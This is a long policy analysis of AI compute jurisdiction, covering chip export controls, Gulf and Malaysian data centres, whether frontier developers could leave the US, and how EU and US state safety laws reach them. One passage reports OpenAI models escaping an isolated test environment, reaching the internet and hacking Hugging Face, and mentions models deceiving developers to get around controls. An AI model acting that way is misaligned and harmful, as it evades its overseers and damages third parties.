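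The researchers combined their result with an estimate that 54% of the world's computing capacity is in the United States, and concluded that Washington may have a legal claim over about 76% of the total. The figure rises to about 82% with Epoch AI's newer estimate of 72% for the United States, and with the American share of foreign AI investment applied only to compute outside both countries. Both figures are rough because the review uses investment as a stand-in for computing power, relies on what governments and companies announce, and ended in late 2024, before the largest Gulf projects.

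A government that hires an American operator for its national data centre is still exposed to American jurisdiction, since a US order to the operator could stop the service. Hiring a domestic operator would remove that exposure but not the dependence on American chip designs, which were used by every AI project in the review that disclosed its chips. Compute described as "sovereign" is usually under national control at only one or two points in the supply chain, and governments should specify which.

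### Chinese developers in Southeast Asia

A developer in Beijing can use a chip in Malaysia almost as easily as one nearby. Lennart Heim, a researcher on compute policy, made this point in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* when the diffusion rule appeared, and noted that the rule did not address it. Until November 2026, Chinese companies could legally rent chips in Southeast Asia that they could not import, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). Although the location of the chips largely determined whether companies could legally use them, it made very little difference to the developer, which presumably kept the same staff, testing and safeguards whichever chips it used.

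The host government is best placed to inspect data centres. Malaysia requires permits for moving American AI chips out of or through the country, according to The Decoder's *Malaysia tightens grip on US AI chip shipments*. In November 2026, its trade minister said that data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. Malaysia has not caught everything, however. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with smuggling.

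American officials have no right to enter a Malaysian data centre, so the November rule makes exporters gather the information for them. An exporter must obtain evidence of how the data centre checks its customers, including whether Chinese owners control them. According to Holland & Knight, if the data centre refuses, the law presumes that the exporter knows the chips are for a restricted use. These checks cover who the customers are, but would not reveal what they were training or whether the model was dangerous.

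Malaysia could shut down a data centre by cutting its power, and the operator could close a customer's account. The United States can only threaten to withhold future chips, unless the operator is American. All of them have to act before training ends, because once the developer has copied the finished weights to China, nobody in Malaysia can control the model.

Renting abroad also makes a Chinese developer's weights less secure from its own point of view, because foreigners run the machines and a foreign government can search them. A cautious developer might therefore train only its less sensitive models there. The effect of closing the rental route on everyone else's safety is unclear. It should slow Chinese developers down, which reduces risk if their models would have been less safe than their competitors', but it could increase risk if they respond by spending less on testing. The rule's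 stated purpose is to protect US national security and foreign policy, and it contains no exemption for Chinese developers with good safeguards.

### The Gulf campuses

The largest Gulf project is a planned campus in Abu Dhabi that will draw five gigawatts. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) announced it in May 2025 as the largest such site outside the United States, with an Emirati company, G42, leading a consortium of American partners. The campus's first cluster, Stargate UAE, involves OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. In late October 2026 the first 200 megawatts had not opened, but G42 still expected them to start that year, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026).

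In July 2026, a US rule moved the Emirates into the group of countries with the most generous export terms, but most Emirati buyers still need a licence for the most advanced chips. G42 and its cloud division, Core42, do not need one until 6 April 2027. EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war* (2026) reports that after that date the two companies must apply for renewal unless they have become US companies. The rule also cleared eight American companies, including Microsoft and OpenAI, for their projects in the country.

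Nobody seems to know what that last condition means. The export-control experts in EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026) had never seen such a clause, and could not tell whether G42 could meet it by registering in an American state or would have to sell a majority stake. Either way, American officials evidently care more about who controls the chips than about where they are. The November rule's exemption for American companies in Southeast Asia follows the same reasoning.

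Emirati authorities can enter the campus or cut its power, while the US government can demand records from the American companies there, order them to stop serving a customer, or let G42's access to new chips lapse. If the two governments stayed on good terms, both could oversee the campus, which might make it safer than a site in either country alone. If they were in dispute, each could interrupt work there, and neither could be sure of controlling what was already stored on the site.

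Any company that serves a model from Abu Dhabi has to keep a copy of its weights there. Location makes little difference to the risk of theft over the internet, because hackers can attack a server in any country. It matters more for theft by staff, because a host state could recruit or pressure its own residents, and for seizure, which a host can carry out with police. No host government is publicly known to have seized a frontier model's weights, and US agencies could in principle seize weights held in the United States. The risk in the Gulf may be higher simply because a second government has physical access.

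The evidence on physical attack is better. During the Iran war in March 2026, strikes hit two Amazon Web Services facilities in the Emirates and damaged two of the company's data-centre zones. In September, Amazon said it could not restore data that customers had kept only in one of its zones there. A developer can guard against such losses by keeping copies of its model weights in several countries, but each copy gives thieves another target.

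Destroying a data centre also does not in itself make AI unsafe. It interrupts a service and perhaps a training run, and might even stop a dangerous model. The danger to the public would come from someone stealing model weights in the confusion, or from monitoring systems failing while copies of the model kept running elsewhere. Neither is known to have happened in March.

### Choosing a site within one country

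Within a country, developers and cloud companies choose sites mostly on the basis of electricity, permits and tax. In *Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used language models to extract these reasons from company reports, policy documents and news coverage. They found that Google and Meta build near renewable power and good network connections, while Microsoft and Oracle choose sites based on regulation and tax incentives. They project that by 2030 data-centre demand will approach half of generating capacity in Ireland, compared with under a tenth in Texas.

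Those differences matter to local residents and grid operators, but the study does not examine AI safety. No published research appears to show that building a data centre in Texas instead of Virginia, for example, has made a model safer. Such an effect would be surprising, because the developer would have the same executives and researchers and answer to the same federal government, and the data centre's operator could guard the building equally well in either state.

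## Whether a frontier developer could move to another country

A frontier developer in conflict with the US government might try to move to another country. Anthropic had reason to consider it in 2026, and a developer facing strict federal safety rules might want to leave too. Being unable to leave would hurt safety when the government pushes a careful company to drop its safeguards, but help when the government makes a careless company adopt them.

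### The argument that developers cannot leave

*Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues that the US government could easily stop a frontier developer from leaving, and probably would. It appeared soon after the Pentagon dispute began.

The essay argues that a company that moved its headquarters to Paris but kept renting servers from Amazon would still rely on a supplier subject to US government orders. To escape US control, it would have to move its chips, money, staff and intellectual property, above all its model weights.

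The US president could stop a developer from moving its chips, money and intellectual property abroad without asking Congress. Shipping AI chips out of the country counts as an export under the Export Administration Regulations, even if the company keeps the chips for itself. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act could cover the money and intellectual property, because a company can hardly move abroad without dealing with a foreign bank, landlord or supplier. Redwood Research thinks that seizing a company would be harder, since it would need Congress. A president could therefore stop a developer from leaving some time before being able to nationalise it.

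A developer could challenge the use of IEEPA by arguing that an American company's decision to move is not the foreign threat that the Act requires. Redwood Research expects the government to overcome this objection, because officials and courts have read the requirement broadly. Even a developer with the better legal argument could fall behind, because a freeze takes effect at once and a court case takes months, during which the company might be unable to pay for compute.

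A developer also could not leave secretly. Hundreds or thousands of employees would have to know. Smugglers typically move chips in batches of a few thousand, but a frontier developer would need to move millions. Those chips sit in large data centres that the government can easily watch. Any bank, shipping company or cloud provider that helped would risk penalties too.

A desperate developer could abandon its assets and start again abroad. Its staff could probably leave with their own savings and whatever they remembered. But they would have no model weights, US investors or US bank accounts, and foreign banks that do business in the United States would avoid them. The US government could also press chip manufacturers not to supply them. Redwood Research concludes that the company would lose its competitive position unless it was already extremely far ahead.

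Leicht reached a similar conclusion about Anthropic in *Can You Poach A Frontier Lab?*. By Leicht's figures, Anthropic had about a million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips coming into service at a single US project, while the EU's entire public stock of AI computing, across its EuroHPC supercomputing programme, was roughly 57,000 chips. This comparison leaves out private data centres in Europe and counts chips of different power as equal, but correcting for both would hardly close a gap of more than 17 to 1. The EU also plans several "AI gigafactories", but Leicht did not expect them to operate before 2028.

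It is less certain that the government would use these powers, because that depends on politics. Redwood Research says the reaction would probably resemble the uproar if the weapons manufacturer Lockheed Martin announced a move to Canada. It expects the government to block even a move to an ally, and points out that the United States has threatened European companies with sanctions to make them follow its policy on Iran.

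### How well the argument survives objections

Critics of the essay replied that the United States was not then enforcing its rule restricting the export of model weights. A developer could apparently have copied its weights, its most valuable property, to a server abroad without breaking any rule that officials enforced.

The order of June 2026 greatly weakened this objection, because the Commerce Department needed only a letter to restrict a model. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) found the legal authority plausible but the facts still unclear. Sending a model's weights to another country looks much more like an ordinary export than remote use does, so a letter forbidding the transfer would probably be easier to defend in court.

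The objection still partly holds, because a letter works only if it arrives before the developer sends its weights abroad. The unenforced rule has now been repealed, so a developer that has received no letter may still be free to copy its weights to many countries. Some copies are already abroad. Lakshmi T (2026), in *Explained*, describes how Anthropic serves Indian customers from Amazon data centres inside India. But those machines belong to an American company, and a copy of today's model loses much of its value within a year or so if its owner cannot train the next one.

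Another objection is that a developer does not need to move its chips, since many developers rent them. It could move its headquarters to London and keep using data centres in Texas. Leicht doubted that the US government would allow this, because it could restrict a foreign company's remote access to American compute. That was a guess when he wrote it, but since November the Bureau has had a rule on renting computing power to companies headquartered in China, which officials could use as a model for a rule on companies headquartered in Britain. The legal doubts about the existing rule would apply to the new one too.

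Renting would also leave the developer dependent on the country it was trying to leave, though it could still be worthwhile for a company that only wanted different company law or lower taxes. Renting from a foreign provider would not remove that dependence if the data centre were in the United States. Anthropic agreed in August 2026 to pay the London company Nscale $45 billion over six years for computing capacity, but the data centre is in West Virginia, according to *Anthropic signs $45B compute deal with Britain's Nscale* (Stanciuc, 2026).

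Critics also argued that an administration that lets Nvidia sell advanced chips to China might not care much if an AI company moved to France. The essay's author treated this as weak evidence that the administration would be more permissive than he had assumed. He replied that chip sales leave profits and jobs in the United States and that officials can stop the next shipment, but could not easily bring back a company that had left. The June order supports his reply, because the same administration cut off every foreign user of an American model five months after loosening its policy on chip sales to China.

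Staff leaving one at a time is the hardest kind of move for the government to prevent. Former employees of Meta and Google DeepMind founded Mistral, the French AI developer, without any US objection. An American researcher needs no export licence to take a job in Paris, although sharing controlled technology there might require one. The government has more power over foreign staff because it can cancel their visas, but doing so would hurt the company by sending its researchers abroad, so this power is badly suited to keeping them in the country. In its filing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic listed "targeted immigration or visa actions affecting our personnel" as a risk but did not claim that any had happened, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic warns Trump administration could target company employees' visas*.

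Such departures could strengthen a foreign competitor over several years, but they would not move the original developer, whose weights, chips and remaining staff would still be under US law.

The argument holds up well for a developer that wants to leave against the government's will, but it applies much less to a move that the government accepts. A president could let a developer move to an allied country as part of a trade or defence agreement, presumably on conditions that kept some American control. Even with permission, the developer would still face Leicht's other obstacles of finding enough compute and enough investors outside the United States.

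### What Britain and Austria offered

Two European governments approached Anthropic in 2026, each after one of its clashes with Washington.

In April, officials at Britain's technology ministry drew up proposals for Amodei to consider on a visit in late May. They ranged from a bigger London office to a dual listing, with Anthropic's shares sold on both the London and New York stock exchanges. City AM's *UK eyes London expansion for Anthropic after US defence clash* reports that the Prime Minister's office supported the work, and quotes someone familiar with the plans calling a dual listing "the dream". London's mayor, Sadiq Khan, also wrote to Amodei to promote the city as a stable base. None of these reported proposals would have moved Anthropic's headquarters or incorporation to Britain.

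Anthropic did expand in London, taking office space for 800 people, about four times its staff there at the time. But *US AI giants are flocking to London. Here's why* (Constantin, 2026) attributes the wider boom to talent and money. AI companies signed for 565,000 square feet of London offices in the first four months of 2026, compared with 211,000 in all of 2025, and OpenAI and Google were expanding too. Anthropic might well have taken the space without the Pentagon dispute or the government's proposals.

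The dual listing did not happen. One person familiar with the talks had already called it aspirational and unlikely, according to PYMNTS. In October Anthropic filed to list on Nasdaq in New York. British savers could apply for shares through local investment platforms, with a minimum of £250 at Hargreaves Lansdown (2026). This was part of the American offer, made under a US prospectus, and it did not move the company's seat to Britain.

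Austria's proposal was more ambitious and less specific. On 28 June, while the export controls were still in force, the Austrian government released a letter from its state secretary for digitalisation, Alexander Pröll, to Henna Virkkunen, the European Commissioner responsible for technology. Pröll asked the EU to explore "the strategic establishment and participation of Anthropic within the European Union". The Express Tribune's *Austria urges Europe to host Anthropic following US curbs on AI access* (2026) reports that he offered legal certainty, market access, capital and compatible values, but did not explain how the move would work and admitted that people would doubt it was possible. The letter offered no compute, which Anthropic would have needed most.

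Two days later the United States lifted the controls, which removed the immediate reason for the proposal. No public evidence suggests that the letter influenced the decision. Leicht had warned in the spring against this kind of public invitation. He reasoned that the US government knew Anthropic could not accept, so an offer would give the company no bargaining power and might force it to prove its loyalty by refusing. The Austrian letter does not seem to have done that much harm, but it is hard to see what Anthropic gained from it.

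Opening an office abroad is different from moving a company's headquarters. The order that June covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, so it applied to a British researcher in the London office as much as to a customer in Vienna. A larger London office would only have increased the number of people affected. Moving the headquarters would put the company, and the executives who can switch a model off, under another government's authority. *Anthropic opens a Singapore office and signs an AI safety MOU* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic also opened an office in Singapore in October and signed an agreement with the government there on AI safety and model evaluation. Such an agreement may improve testing, but it does not move the company's headquarters.

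Leicht proposes that allied democracies host American developers' offices and data centres, attracting a sizeable minority of their compute and business with government contracts, pension-fund investment and easier building permits. These countries would also reassure the American government that nobody is taking its companies away. Over time, this could give a developer somewhere to go if conditions at home became intolerable. Redwood Research expects even a gradual departure to provoke a backlash. The American government has so far tolerated foreign offices and even encouraged some foreign data centres, but in each case the company stayed American. Nobody has tested how the government would react to a developer that was plainly preparing to leave.

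### A Chinese company that did move

Butterfly Effect, the parent company of Manus, is the closest test case, although it is not a frontier developer. Manus is an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks for its user, and the company does not need enormous data centres of its own. That should have made Butterfly Effect much easier to move than Anthropic.

Butterfly Effect began in Beijing in 2022. In May 2025 it raised $75 million in a round led by the American investment firm Benchmark Capital. The US government then investigated Benchmark under rules that restrict American investment in Chinese AI. According to a source quoted in News' *Caught between great powers* (2026), the company had planned to move only a small team to Singapore but moved all its operations because of the investigation. It laid off dozens of staff in Beijing and Wuhan, sent its core personnel to Singapore and blocked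 Chinese users.

In December 2025, Meta announced that it was buying Manus for a reported $2 billion. The deal closed that month, and Meta had already integrated the business by the time China objected (O'Melveny, 2026). In March 2026, reports emerged that China had barred two of the founders from leaving the country while it reviewed the sale. On 27 April, China's main economic planning agency prohibited the acquisition and ordered the parties to undo it.

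Earlier shareholders, including Tencent, ZhenFund and Sequoia China, bought Manus back from Meta for $2 billion, according to Caixin's *Manus正式恢复独立运营 创始团队重新掌舵* (2026). Manus became independent again on 1 September, with its founders in charge. In October its parent raised more than $500 million in a round led by Boyu Capital and IDG Capital. The Standard's *Manus raises more than US$500 million after Meta exit* lists Tencent among the other investors. Global Times' *Manus builds China team, pushes for domestic comeback after Meta acquisition unwound* reports that Manus has also begun hiring a team to build products for China, the market it had abandoned.

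Beijing still had considerable power over Butterfly Effect after the move. It remained a registered company in China, which gave the authorities a legal basis for reviewing the sale, and China's border police could stop its two founders from leaving the country. Redwood Research's argument about the United States depends mainly on the government's ability to freeze assets, but a government that can keep a company's founders in the country may not need to use that power.

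Singapore offered Manus little protection. Its government said that the affair had broken no local law and that it respected other countries' security concerns, according to a Caixin headline. A small country with a lot of trade to lose has good reason to avoid a dispute over a company founded elsewhere. A developer choosing a new country therefore has to consider whether that country would defend it against the old one.

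The case is limited as evidence because China let the relocation stand for months and intervened only after an American company bought the business. Manus might have been left alone in Singapore if it had not sold. Sherlock Xia, a lawyer quoted by A News, nevertheless took the order as a signal that Chinese companies can no longer shed their nationality by moving. Founders who want to leave will probably now try to do so earlier, before they have anything the Chinese government wants to keep.

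### Threats to leave

A company might gain something by threatening to leave even if it would rather stay. Redwood Research believes that AI companies have used such threats against regulation before but no longer can, because a departure from the United States is not credible. OpenAI's experience suggests that whether such a threat is credible depends on what the company is threatening to leave.

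In May 2023, while the EU was negotiating its AI Act, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters in London that the company would try to comply but would stop operating in Europe if it could not. Within days he wrote that OpenAI had no plans to leave. The following year the EU passed the Act, which imposes duties on developers of general-purpose models. OpenAI still sells its products in the EU.

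Altman had threatened to leave a market, which is much easier than moving a company. No export control stops a developer from turning off its service in France. But the developer would lose revenue and give competitors an opening, which presumably explains why Altman backed down so quickly. As OpenAI had wanted, the final Act did not automatically class general-purpose models as high-risk. But OpenAI and others had also lobbied for this in the ordinary way, so how much the threat contributed is unknown.

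In September 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI executives had discussed leaving California if opposition there blocked the company's restructuring. OpenAI denied having any such plan. A month later it promised Attorney General Rob Bonta that it would stay, as part of the agreement that let the restructuring go ahead. OpenAI seems to have gained a little from its mobility, since a promise to stay is worth something only if the company might otherwise leave. It still had to accept Bonta's safety conditions.

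A company can threaten to leave an American state more credibly than it can threaten to leave the United States, because a move to Texas requires no export licence and the chips can stay where they are. Changing the state of incorporation is easier still. Inference Magazine's *AI and Jurisdictional Choice* points out that Tesla and SpaceX both moved their incorporation from Delaware to Texas once this needed only a simple majority of shareholders instead of a unanimous vote. Delaware gets about a third of its revenue from taxes on companies registered there, so it has to take such threats seriously.

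The June order may have made companies' threats to move abroad slightly more believable by giving them a stronger motive to leave. An analyst quoted in Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Block Marks US Reversal, Warning to Silicon Valley* (2026) warned that a sweeping directive could push innovation offshore. That seems more likely for new companies, which can choose where to start, than for a developer with a million chips in American data centres.

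### Whether AI workers would make developers more mobile

Inference Magazine makes the opposite forecast for companies in general. It argues that firms stay where they are partly because their employees live there, and that this tie will weaken as AI systems, which can run in any data centre with spare capacity, do more of the work. Companies would then choose locations with plentiful compute, cheap electricity and light regulation. The magazine compares the possible change to the effect of container shipping on manufacturing.

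It also gives reasons for caution. Companies still need headquarters, managers and shareholders, and they want to do business in large markets. Much of science's practical knowledge and specialised equipment is in existing institutions, and building a new laboratory elsewhere is inconvenient. The magazine forecasts a general direction and declines to make a narrow prediction, even about science.

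Customers of AI companies already have some of this freedom. According to Lakshmi T., the start-up Lindy moved all its Claude traffic to the Chinese developer DeepSeek during the June shutdown. Lindy could do this because it bought AI as a service and another supplier was available.

For the forecast to hold for a frontier developer, AI systems would also have to do most of the research, including the judgement that currently comes from a few hundred senior people, so that the company could do without any staff who refused to move. Another country would need enough compute to train frontier models as well as run them, and the developer would have to be able to use that compute without American permission. Investors would have to keep backing the company after it moved, and the developer would need a legal way to get its weights out of the United States.

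The last condition is the most awkward, because AI models would be doing the staff's work. The president has no simple way to stop a few dozen human researchers from moving abroad, but the Commerce Department can forbid a company to export a model's weights, which are useless without chips that need licences of their own. As AI replaces human staff, a frontier developer would rely less on the part of its operation that can most easily leave the country and more on the parts that the government can most easily keep there. Unless good chips become available from a supplier outside American control, automation would probably tie these companies more closely to the United States, even as it freed their customers to move.

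## How far one jurisdiction's safety law reaches developers based elsewhere

A market-access rule binds anyone who offers a product in a territory, wherever the seller is based, so even a developer that cannot leave the United States has to follow other governments' rules if it wants to sell in their markets. The EU's AI Act works this way. If Anthropic moved from San Francisco to Singapore, it would still have to comply with the Act unless it gave up its European customers.

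Market-access rules are the main reason a developer's location may matter less than it seems. If every large market required the same tests, a developer would have to run them no matter where it was based. But these rules work through the threat to stop sales, so they give a government much less power over models that the developer does not sell or that people can get without buying.

### What the laws require

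The EU's duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. (A July 2026 amendment delayed other parts of the Act, mainly the rules on high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring, according to National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*.)

Every provider must document its model, inform the companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. According to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them for weaknesses and misuse, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents, and protect the models and their hardware from attack. The Act presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10^25 computing operations, and the Commission can designate smaller models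 too.

A voluntary code of practice gives developers a standard way to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral have signed it. *Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026) describes each of its measures. Signatories must give independent evaluators free access to their models, and must send an unredacted copy of their safety framework to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. If a signatory finds a model's risk unacceptable, it must keep the model off the market, or withdraw or restrict it, until it has added safeguards and assessed the risk again. But developers set their own criteria for acceptable risk, which weakens this duty considerably.

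California's SB 53, passed in 2025, applies to anyone who has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, or has started to. It places heavier duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. According to the full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), these developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it, and must publish a summary of their risk assessments with each new frontier model. The law sets no maximum acceptable level of risk. Developers are liable for breaking their own frameworks, but they can change them if they publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days.

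SB 53 doesn't specify where a developer must be based or sell, so its wording would cover a company in Beijing that had never served a Californian. In practice, a Californian court can hear a case only if the company has some connection with the state, and the US Constitution limits how far one state may burden business in others. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, by contrast, covers only models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York", according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. MultiState thinks this clause could help the Act survive a constitutional challenge.

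| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers it | Offering a general-purpose model in the EU; stricter duties above 10^25 operations or by designation | Training a model with more than 10^26 operations; stricter duties above $500 million in revenue | The same compute and revenue thresholds, plus a link between the model and New York |
| Main safety duties | Test models, reduce systemic risks, secure the model | Publish and follow a safety framework; publish risk assessments; report on risks from internal use | Publish a safety framework and transparency reports |
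| Deadline for reporting incidents | Depends on severity, under the code | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Largest penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Enforcement by early December 2026 | Formal requests for information | A watchdog's complaint about OpenAI; a state lawsuit under older laws | None, as it takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

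The New York penalties, as reported in Best Law Firms' *New York's RAISE Act's Implications for AI Companies*, are much smaller than the European ones. For a developer with $20 billion in revenue, the EU's maximum fine would be $600 million, or 600 times California's $1 million maximum for one violation. A company of that size is unlikely to change a release date to avoid a $1 million fine. The American laws probably have more effect through the disclosures they require, which journalists, investors and other states' lawyers can use.

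Illinois passed a similar law in 2026, SB 315, which is too new to have much of an enforcement record. Unlike California and New York, Illinois requires developers of frontier models to undergo third-party evaluation. Legislators in both of those states considered this requirement and dropped it, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine sets of frontier AI rules by CSIS, a Washington research institute. No frontier developer has its headquarters in Illinois, so SB 315 could become the best American test of the market-access argument. An evaluation done to comply with the Illinois law will cover the same model that the developer sells everywhere else.

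### How governments have used these laws

The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026. (Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August; other sources say 29 August.) One set asked developers about security, outside evaluation, and how they monitor models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Chinese companies were among the recipients. The EU could therefore question developers in California and China about how they build their models, whether or not they had an office in Europe.

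The Commission can request information from a developer without alleging a breach. If the answers are inadequate, it can evaluate the model itself, restrict access to it in the EU and impose a fine. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) notes that the Commission can evaluate a model even before release. But the unit that would do this had only 36 staff when the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). A panel of 60 outside scientists also advises the Commission, but a single frontier developer probably has more people testing its models than the EU does.

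California received its first public complaint under SB 53 in February 2026. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law when it released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, told Fortune (2026) that the alleged breach was especially embarrassing because the law requires so little: "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. The Attorney General's office replied that it was committed to enforcing state law but announced no case.

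In a much more serious incident in July, OpenAI models escaped during a test from an environment that was supposed to be isolated, reached the internet and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 did not cover this. The law requires developers to report a loss of control only if it causes death or injury. They must also report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, but only if this materially raises the risk of a catastrophe. The threshold for a catastrophe is more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53 and a stricter bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, thinks it was a mistake to leave out incidents like this.

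California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November for creating a public nuisance and breaking the state's Unfair Competition Law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Both legal grounds are much older than SB 53, and neither is specific to AI. Bonta wants a judge to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make it give up profits from the risky ones. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

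At least eight states had already sued OpenAI over harm they say ChatGPT did to its users. Any state with ChatGPT users can bring such a case. Bonta's case is about what OpenAI does inside its own research operation, and he is much better placed to bring it because the company is in San Francisco.

### When a local rule becomes a global one

A market-access rule formally covers only one territory, but companies sometimes find it cheaper to follow the rule everywhere. The political scientist David Vogel called this the California effect in 1995, and its European version is the Brussels effect. Companies can apply the strict rule worldwide (a de facto effect), or other governments can copy it (a de jure effect). Vogel illustrated the de jure effect with car emissions. Congress raised national standards to California's level in 1990, and in 1994 twelve eastern states asked to adopt California's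 newer, stricter ones.

Josephson, in *A California Effect For Artificial Intelligence*, uses five conditions for the de facto effect, taken from the legal scholar Anu Bradford:

- The market is large enough that leaving it would cost a company more than complying.
- The government has the expertise and powers to catch and punish violations.
- Its voters and politicians want strict rules.
- Companies cannot escape the rule by moving whatever it regulates.
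- One compliant product for everyone costs less than separate versions for strict and lax markets.

The EU clearly meets the first condition, with about 450 million people. It has the legal powers to meet the second, but not yet the staff. California is harder to judge. It has 39 million people, and its government was willing to sue OpenAI, a company that helps keep the state budget in surplus. Anthropic and OpenAI account for about half of the $366 billion in AI-related venture capital that California attracted in 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). But most of the leading American developers are based in California, so their compliance with SB 53 is weak evidence that Californian law can reach developers elsewhere.

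The last two conditions depend on which part of a developer's work the rule covers. Training a frontier model is so expensive that a developer will usually build one and sell it everywhere. A rule about what goes into the model at the start of training, such as its data, is therefore hard to confine to one region. Moving the data centre wouldn't avoid such a rule if it applied to every model sold in the territory. But a developer can copy a partly trained model and finish the copies differently for each region, so a rule about the last stages of training is easier to confine.

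Rules on testing should spread most easily, because a test of whether a model can help someone make a bioweapon gives the same result wherever it is run, and the developer pays for it once. But the developer may not act on the result everywhere. It could add a safeguard only for European users, or release the model in every country except those that forbid it.

Release is the stage at which developers can most easily treat countries differently. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality in June, but companies routinely use payment details and internet addresses to sort customers by country. Some people will use a VPN to get around a country-level block, but the block still lets a company obey a strict government without giving people elsewhere the same protection.

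### The predictions and what followed

Before the EU passed its AI Act, Josephson estimated how likely each of three kinds of Californian rule was to spread through companies' own choices. Josephson gave about 80% to a rule requiring safety features in any model trained on Californians' personal information, because developers cannot easily remove one state's residents from their data. A rule that applied above a certain amount of training compute got only about 20%, because Josephson saw little public appetite for regulating large models and thought companies could split off a less-trained version for California. A Californian copy of the EU's draft Act got about 80%.

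That last figure relied partly on an earlier study, *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) by Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung. They tentatively predicted that parts of the proposed EU Act would spread in both ways, with the strongest effect on large American companies selling what the Act calls high-risk systems.

Nobody can check the high-risk prediction yet, because the EU has postponed most of those duties until at least December 2027. The doubt about whether Californians would want regulation was wrong, since SB 53 uses a compute threshold. But SB 53 mostly requires developers to publish information and doesn't prescribe any safety features, so it doesn't really test the 20% estimate. A developer gains nothing by showing its safety framework only to Californians, and anyone in the world can read it.

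The prediction that governments would copy one another has been more accurate. New York rewrote its law in March 2026 to follow California's closely, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes. CSIS found that all the rules it compared require developers to write and publish a safety framework, and to assess and reduce a model's dangers. EU law still covers more models and more kinds of harm than any American state's.

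EU and California laws do not account for all of this. The demanding American bills failed, and the ones that passed resemble what the leading companies were already doing. According to SB 53's preamble, the major developers had voluntarily adopted safety frameworks before the law required them. A law that copies existing practice can still be useful, because it makes the practice harder to abandon and extends it to companies that never adopted it. But if OpenAI and Anthropic would have published these documents anyway, their compliance in several jurisdictions is weak evidence of how far any one law reaches.

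### Products kept out of the strict market

A company that dislikes a government's rule can stop selling there or delay its launch. In May 2023 Google offered its Bard chatbot in about 180 countries, but not in the EU. In June, Ireland's data protection regulator said Google had not given it enough information. Google launched Bard in the EU in July, after giving users more information and more control over their data. The regulator got what it wanted through the delay, which kept Bard from European users for only two months.

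In July 2024, Meta announced that it would not release its upcoming multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, in the EU, blaming an unpredictable regulatory environment. The licence for the vision models it released that autumn gave no rights to people or companies based in the EU, although Europeans could still use products that others had built with the models. Meta did not change the models for the rest of the world, so this was not an example of the Brussels effect, in which companies follow EU rules worldwide.

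Both disputes were mainly about personal data. Withholding a product protects Europeans' data fairly well, because a chatbot they cannot use collects little of it. It protects them much less from the dangers that frontier safety laws are meant to address. If a developer sold a model with strong hacking abilities everywhere except the EU, a criminal in another country could use it to attack a hospital in Lyon.

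### Weights that anyone can download

In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority ordered the Chinese developer DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data. DeepSeek had told the authority that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The app disappeared from Italian app stores, but people in Italy could still download the weights of DeepSeek's R1 model, which the company had published ten days before the order.

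This did not make the Italian order ineffective, because someone who runs R1 on their own computer sends no data to China. But if the authority's complaint had been that R1 gave dangerous answers, blocking the app would have done little. A user with the weights can also retrain the model to remove its safeguards.

Developers can't avoid the AI Act's systemic-risk duties by publishing weights under an open licence, as Arab48 points out. The Commission can still fine the developer, and European companies have good reason not to build products on a model that breaks the law. But the Commission can't recall copies of the weights that have already been downloaded, and it may not be able to collect the fine if the developer has no staff, property or paying customers in Europe.

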